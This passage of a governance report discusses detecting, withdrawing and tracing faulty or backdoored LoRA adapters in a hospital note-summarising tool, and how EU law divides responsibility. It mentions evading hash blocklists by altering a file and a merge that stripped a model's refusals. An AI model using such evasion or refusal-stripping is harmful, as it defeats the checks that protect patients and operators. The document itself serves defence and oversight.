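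### Signals that warrant investigation

Most unusual events have a harmless explanation, so the team needs to know what to check first.

| Signal | Possible harmless cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| An adapter loads or changes outside a planned release | An urgent repair | Compare its hash with the approved configuration |
| A live model has no registry entry | A team in a hurry | Find out who deployed it and where the files came from |
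| The server receives requests from a new source or opens an outgoing connection | New monitoring software | Identify the program at the other end |
| Someone repeatedly requests adapters that don't exist | A typing error in an application | Identify the application |
| An adapter's page disappears from the hub | The author tidying up | Ask the author |
| The number of missing allergies rises | A new layout for notes | Rerun a fixed set of test notes |

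The last signal needs a threshold. Suppose the hospital's program for comparing notes with summaries normally flags 2% of summaries, mostly because of abbreviations. At 500 summaries a day, that is 10 flags a day on average. If the flags are independent, chance alone would produce a day with 20 or more about once a year, so 20 flags in a day is a reasonable threshold for investigating.

This check would miss a backdoor that affected one summary a month. The team can also run a fixed set of notes through the live server every night and compare the summaries with those from the approval tests. A difference would suggest that the configuration has changed, even if all the records match. Batching can change the summaries slightly, so the team should compare facts rather than exact wording.

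### Withdrawing an adapter

Suppose the university group writes to say that some of its training summaries left out penicillin allergies. The integrator could respond in this order:

1. **Block new use.** Mark the summarising adapter and every configuration that contains it as withdrawn, and make the servers refuse them. Don't delete the files yet. MLflow warns that deletion is irrevocable, and the team needs the files to investigate the fault and search for copies.
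2. **Protect the hospital.** Tell the hospital at once and switch to the last approved configuration without the adapter. If there isn't one, clinicians have to write the summaries themselves until there is. Restart the servers, because moving an alias doesn't remove a model that a server has already loaded. A restart also clears cached results from memory.
3. **Find every copy.** Search storage for the hashes of the adapter's files. A search by name isn't enough, because KServe, for example, replaces some characters in adapter names when it creates folders.
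4. **Find everything made from it.** Search the build records for the same hashes, then search for anything made from the results. A merged model may itself be the base of another product.
5. **Notify everyone else who received it.** Give them the hashes, the affected versions and dates, the fault, and what to do. Ask each of them to confirm that they have removed it. Contracts and laws may set deadlines for this.
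6. **Review earlier answers.** Use the logs to list the affected summaries. After 40 days of use there would be about 20,000. The comparison program can check them all, and clinicians can start with notes that mention penicillin.
7. **Confirm the removal.** Check the hashes on every live server and try to load the adapter. The attempt should fail.

The third step usually takes more searching than people expect:

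| Where copies may be | How they got there |
|---|---|
| Other parts of the registry, and other teams' accounts | MLflow copies a version when an engineer promotes it, and AWS users can share models between accounts |
| Server disks | KServe downloads adapters to a local folder, and NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes automatic caching of downloads |
| The memory of running servers | The server loaded the adapter before the block |
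| Containers and backups | Someone packed the adapter with other software |
| Engineers' computers | Someone tried it out |

A hash search finds only exact copies. Amazon's service stores an adapter as a compressed archive, whose hash differs from those of the files inside, so the team has to open each archive and hash its files. If someone converted an adapter from pickle to safetensors, the team should search for both hashes recorded at intake.

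A list of forbidden hashes is easy to evade. Changing one character of the model card changes that file's hash, and saving the weights again can change theirs. Servers that accept only approved hashes reject these altered copies automatically.

### Copies and merges outside the registry

The university group could also remove the adapter from Hugging Face, which would stop new downloads from that page. Removal wouldn't affect copies that people already have, because an adapter file has no link back to the hub and works offline. Other accounts may also have published copies. A user who never revisits the page may not learn that the author withdrew the adapter. The registry owner can reduce this risk by running a program each week that checks whether each adapter's page still exists and whether its author has posted a warning.

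Merged models are the hardest to find, because many different sets of adapters could produce the same merged weights. An investigator who has the base model can subtract it and compare the remainder with the withdrawn adapter's correction. Suppose two corrections are the same size and point in unrelated directions. After a merge at 0.7 and 0.3, the cosine similarity between the remainder and each correction is:

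0.7 / √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.92

0.3 / √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.39

The first would be easy to recognise, but the second would not, because unrelated authors' adapters for the same task and base averaged 0.424 in Kawamoto and colleagues' tests. A model with somebody else's German adapter could therefore look more suspicious than one that contained the vendor's. They tested image models, so the figure may differ for language models, and quantization would make the comparison even less precise.

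If a merged model has no build record, the integrator usually can't prove that it is free of the withdrawn adapter. The safest course is to retire the model and build a new one from admitted parts. Even with a good record, the integrator couldn't restore a sound model by subtracting the summarising adapter from the hospital's 4-bit model, because rounding has already altered the weights. The integrator should go back to the original base model and the German adapter, merge in a replacement for the summarising adapter, and test the result as a new configuration.

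## Dividing responsibility among hubs, vendors, integrators and operators

The integrator can withdraw a faulty adapter only if someone tells it about the fault. In the hospital case, nobody has to report faults to the integrator or test the two adapters together unless a law or a contract requires it.

### How everyone can assume that someone else checked

Suppose the finished tool leaves out an allergy. The university group had tested its summarising adapter on English notes and assumed any hospital would retest it. The hub had scanned the files for malware, and the integrator took the clean result to mean that someone had examined the adapter. The vendor had tested its German adapter on the unmodified base model and expected customers to check anything they added. The integrator tested each adapter alone and relied on the hospital's acceptance trial to find problems in the summaries. The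 hospital received a signed build record and a list of passed tests, and assumed the tests covered the finished tool.

These assumptions are understandable, but nobody ran the two adapters together. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) cites earlier research that describes a limited "accountability horizon", meaning that a company often can't identify all the suppliers behind its product, and those suppliers often don't know that the product exists.

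| Party | What it knows | What it can test | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | How it trained the base model and its safeguards | The base model, alone or with sample adapters | Which adapters people add |
| University group | Its training notes and settings | Its adapter on the base version it used | The German adapter and the hospital's notes |
| Vendor | The German adapter's data and known weaknesses | Its adapter, and any partner adapter a customer names | The final merge, unless the integrator describes it |
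| Hub | Accounts, upload history and files | Files, and each adapter on its declared base | What people do after downloading |
| Integrator | The whole deployed configuration | The exact combination it will deliver | Most of the training data |
| Hospital | Its patients, its notes and the errors clinicians report | The finished tool on real notes | What each adapter contributes, unless it gets the parts |

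Only the party that chooses a combination of adapters can test it before delivery, and that party isn't always the integrator. If the hospital's own engineers later add a third adapter, only they can test the new configuration, so they should be responsible for testing it.

### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider of an AI system, roughly the party that markets it under its own name. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that becomes the provider of a chatbot by building it on someone else's model and offering it under its own brand. By the same reasoning, the integrator is the provider of the hospital's tool, including the parts it didn't make.

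The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a tool that just shortens notes for clinicians may not be one. It would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, or if it were meant to rank emergency patients for treatment. Splitting the tool into separate summarising and translating systems probably wouldn't change its classification. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

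Article 25 covers responsibility along the supply chain. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets out three ways in which another party can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification to the system.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

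The hospital could turn the summaries tool into a high-risk system without changing its weights, by starting to use it to rank emergency patients. The integrator would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the tool must not become a high-risk system.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model or component, setting out the information, access and help the supplier will provide. The vendor of the German adapter would need one. The university group probably wouldn't, because the rule exempts components published under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so an open licence alone wouldn't exempt the base model's developer. Article 25 doesn't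 mention adapters, so a court could interpret any of this differently.

An agreement with the base developer may be impossible in practice if the integrator simply downloaded the model. Schnurr proposes that the duty should cover only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that each supplier should collect what it needs from its own suppliers. That would work for the vendor, but it wouldn't get the integrator any information about the summarising adapter, the part it knows least about, because the adapter's makers have no contract with anyone.

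The law is less clear when several complete systems interact. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each of which passes its own assessment. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to guide anaesthesia and to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates it on newer patients. This update is planned and improves accuracy, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarms may now work worse, because their vendor validated them on the old scores. Schnurr finds no obvious way to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital. Responsibility is easier to assign when adapters are merged into one model, because one company chose the combination and sells it as one system.

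The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An integrator that signs a three-year contract with an adapter vendor today should still include the Article 25 terms, because the rules will start to apply before the contract ends.

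### Why an adapter's author rarely becomes a model provider

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Someone who modifies such a model could in principle take on these duties.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The text, which the trade site PPC Land (2025) reproduces, gives this approximation for large language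 models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose the base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The university group trained its adapter on three passes through 20,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each, or 60 million tokens in total.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
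| Training the base model | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| The Commission's threshold | One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Training the adapter | 6 × 8 billion × 60 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |

The adapter falls below the threshold by a factor of about 83,000. Even this overstates its share, because LoRA training does not calculate updates for the frozen weights. The group would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

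If the group doesn't know how much computation went into the base model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the base model has systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is more than 11,000 times the computation used to train the adapter. The European Commission confirms in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

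The compute threshold sensibly protects small developers, but it is a poor measure of the risk from combining adapters. Merging two adapters takes almost no computation, yet in Ding's experiment the merge alone removed a model's refusals. Because the threshold is only indicative, a regulator could still consider how a merge changes a model's capabilities, but a lost refusal or a missing allergy may not count as a change in capability.

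Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must keep a modified model compliant when the change is too small to count as creating a new model. The base developer's documents will describe the model without adapters, and possibly nobody has to update them. According to Schnurr, the Act also doesn't appear to require people who modify an AI system to tell its original provider, so a base developer may never learn that a popular kind of adapter weakens its model's safeguards.

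### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

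According to the law firm DLA Piper, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence so that third-party parts, including open-source ones, don't compromise its product's security. If it finds a vulnerability in such a part, it must report it to the part's maintainer, Lewis Silkin notes. For the hospital's integrator, due diligence would plausibly mean the file checks, fixed hashes and backdoor screening it should be doing already. If it found a malicious file in the summarising adapter, it would have to reject the file and tell the university group.

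The Act concerns security, so a non-malicious interaction that drops an allergy from a summary is probably outside it. The Act also excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules. The integrator therefore has to decide whether its tool is a medical device before it can tell which of these laws applies.

Open-source publishers have duties under the Act only if they supply their software commercially, for example by charging for it or by requiring personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. Lewis Silkin adds that accepting voluntary donations doesn't normally make the supply commercial. The duties therefore probably apply to a vendor that sells an adapter but not to a university group that posts one for free.

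Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use can count as "stewards", with lighter duties. Linklaters reports that an earlier draft of the Commission's guidance linked responsibility for a project to whoever publishes and effectively controls it, rather than to everyone with permission to edit the code. A hub doesn't control most of the adapters it stores. According to the Act's introductory text, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't amount to putting it on the market.

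### What official guidance asks for

Voluntary guidance fills some of the gaps these laws leave. SP 800-218A, NIST's 2024 secure development profile for generative AI, is the most specific on adapters. It recommends verifying the integrity, provenance and security of acquired components before use, and its list of components includes "adaptation layers", a term that covers adapters. It also recommends scanning and testing these components, and mentions integration testing as one option, but it doesn't explain how to test several adapters together.

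EN 304 223, an AI security baseline from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers and operators to repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and to document their reasons if they choose a poorly documented component. Developers must also treat a major update as a new version and test it again. These requirements refer to models, components and systems rather than adapters, so it is unclear whether adding an adapter counts as a major update. It should, because an adapter can change a model so much.

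In their 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the British and American cybersecurity agencies and their partners argue that companies that supply AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain, because those users often can't assess the risks themselves. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency published with partner agencies in 2024, advises organisations that run models to inspect imported models in a separate secure environment and to fully evaluate an updated model before redeploying it.

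| Guidance | Covers adapters by name? | Asks for tests of the whole system? | Covers interactions between adapters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's profile | Yes, as "adaptation layers" | Yes, in general terms | No |
| ETSI's baseline | No | Yes, before release | No |
| The 2023 agency guidelines | No | Only in general terms | No |
| The 2024 deployment advice | No | Yes, before redeployment | No |

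An integrator could follow any of these documents in good faith and still test each adapter only separately. A hospital that asks for "compliance with NIST guidance" should also require tests of the exact combination of adapters.

### Warranties and liability

Hub terms and open licences put most of the risk on whoever uses the files. Hugging Face provides its service "as is" and makes users responsible for what they upload. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences also disclaim warranties and exclude most liability. Under Apache 2.0, users are responsible for deciding whether the work suits their purpose.

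This is fair to a university group that earns nothing from its adapter, and few people would publish one on any other terms. But Apache 2.0 lets anyone who redistributes the work offer a warranty and charge for it, if they do so on their own behalf. So the integrator could give the hospital a warranty on the whole tool, including the free adapter, but couldn't pass a claim on to the university.

A disclaimer between companies doesn't bind an injured patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in it.

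### A workable division of duties

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 article, proposes dividing duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. By these criteria, the integrator should be responsible for the combination, because it chooses the parts, can foresee that they might interact, earns money from the result and has the means to test it. The hospital also benefits, but it can't do much about a fault inside the weights.

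| Party | Main duty | Evidence it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Test the base model's safeguards and announce new versions | Version hashes, test results and known weaknesses |
| Adapter author or vendor | Test the adapter on its declared base | Signed files, base version, a description of the data, paired safety results and known failures |
| Hub | Scan files, keep a history of changes and publish withdrawals | Scan results by file and date, and the account's history |
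| Integrator | Test and approve the deployed configuration | Build record, bill of materials, full test results and limits on use |
| Hospital | Use the tool as approved, monitor it and report errors | Affected summaries, times and request numbers |

The university group has no contract, so its row records a request rather than a duty. If the group doesn't supply the evidence, the integrator has to produce it or choose another adapter.

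The integrator can put the rest into its contracts. Schnurr recommends combining information that the supplier must send unprompted with information that the customer can ask for. Applied to the German adapter, the contract could include these terms, with the time limits as examples:

- **Changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new version and never replaces files under an old version number.
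- **Faults.** The vendor reports a suspected dangerous fault within 24 hours, even if it appeared in another customer's product.
- **Questions.** The vendor answers requests that the integrator needs for a stated legal duty or an investigation. Schnurr suggests tying requests to a purpose, so that suppliers aren't flooded with speculative ones.
- **Secrets.** If the vendor won't reveal its training data, an independent auditor examines the data and signs a short report.
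- **Testing.** The integrator may test the adapter with any other adapter and show the results to the hospital.
- **Withdrawal.** The vendor helps to trace copies, and the integrator confirms removal.

The hardest contract term to negotiate is who is responsible for a fault that appears only when adapters are combined. The vendor can truthfully argue that its adapter met its specification, and the integrator that it couldn't have predicted the interaction. The contract should still make the integrator responsible to the hospital, since the integrator chose the pair. The vendor should have to help investigate, and should share the cost if it advertised its adapter as suitable for merging with others or concealed a known conflict.

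The hospital's contract with the integrator needs equivalent terms, plus a ban on changing the configuration without the hospital's agreement. It should also give the hospital a copy of the test results, because a certificate marked "passed" wouldn't show whether anyone had tested both adapters together at 4 bits.

### Should hubs do more?

EU law currently places few obligations on hubs. When a developer uploads a general-purpose model to someone else's repository, the Commission's guidelines treat the developer, not the host, as the provider. The Brussels research centre CERRE (2025) observes that the AI Act barely addresses platforms that host many models, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information.

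The best argument for giving hubs more duties is that they can do some work once for everyone. If a thousand companies download an adapter, each has to find out which base model version it fits, whereas the hub could refuse any upload that doesn't name one. The hub can also see that one account has published 13 suspicious repositories, and it could notify anyone who downloaded an adapter while logged in if that adapter is later withdrawn.

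Hugging Face could also afford some behavioural tests. At ten minutes each, testing the roughly 180,000 adapters it may now host would take 30,000 GPU-hours, or about 12 days on 100 GPUs. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost $90,000. Testing every pair of adapters would cost about $8 billion, so the integrator would still have to test combinations.

Putting legal pressure on hubs to test adapters carries risks. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 1,800 of those 180,000 adapters, and a hub might remove them all rather than investigate. Large companies could cope with more paperwork and appeals, but a student with a useful adapter for a rare language might give up. Some adapter authors would move to file-sharing sites that do no checks. A badge for passing the hub's safety test could also make the original problem worse, since integrators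 already treat a clean malware scan as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

On balance, hubs should have to do more to establish basic facts for all users: who controls an account, which base version an adapter declares, what changed between versions and whether the author has withdrawn it. They could also publish basic safety results, labelled with the base model and precision tested. They shouldn't have to certify that an adapter is safe in a product they have never seen. That is the integrator's duty, and integrators would have another reason to skip safety testing if a hub appeared to take it on.
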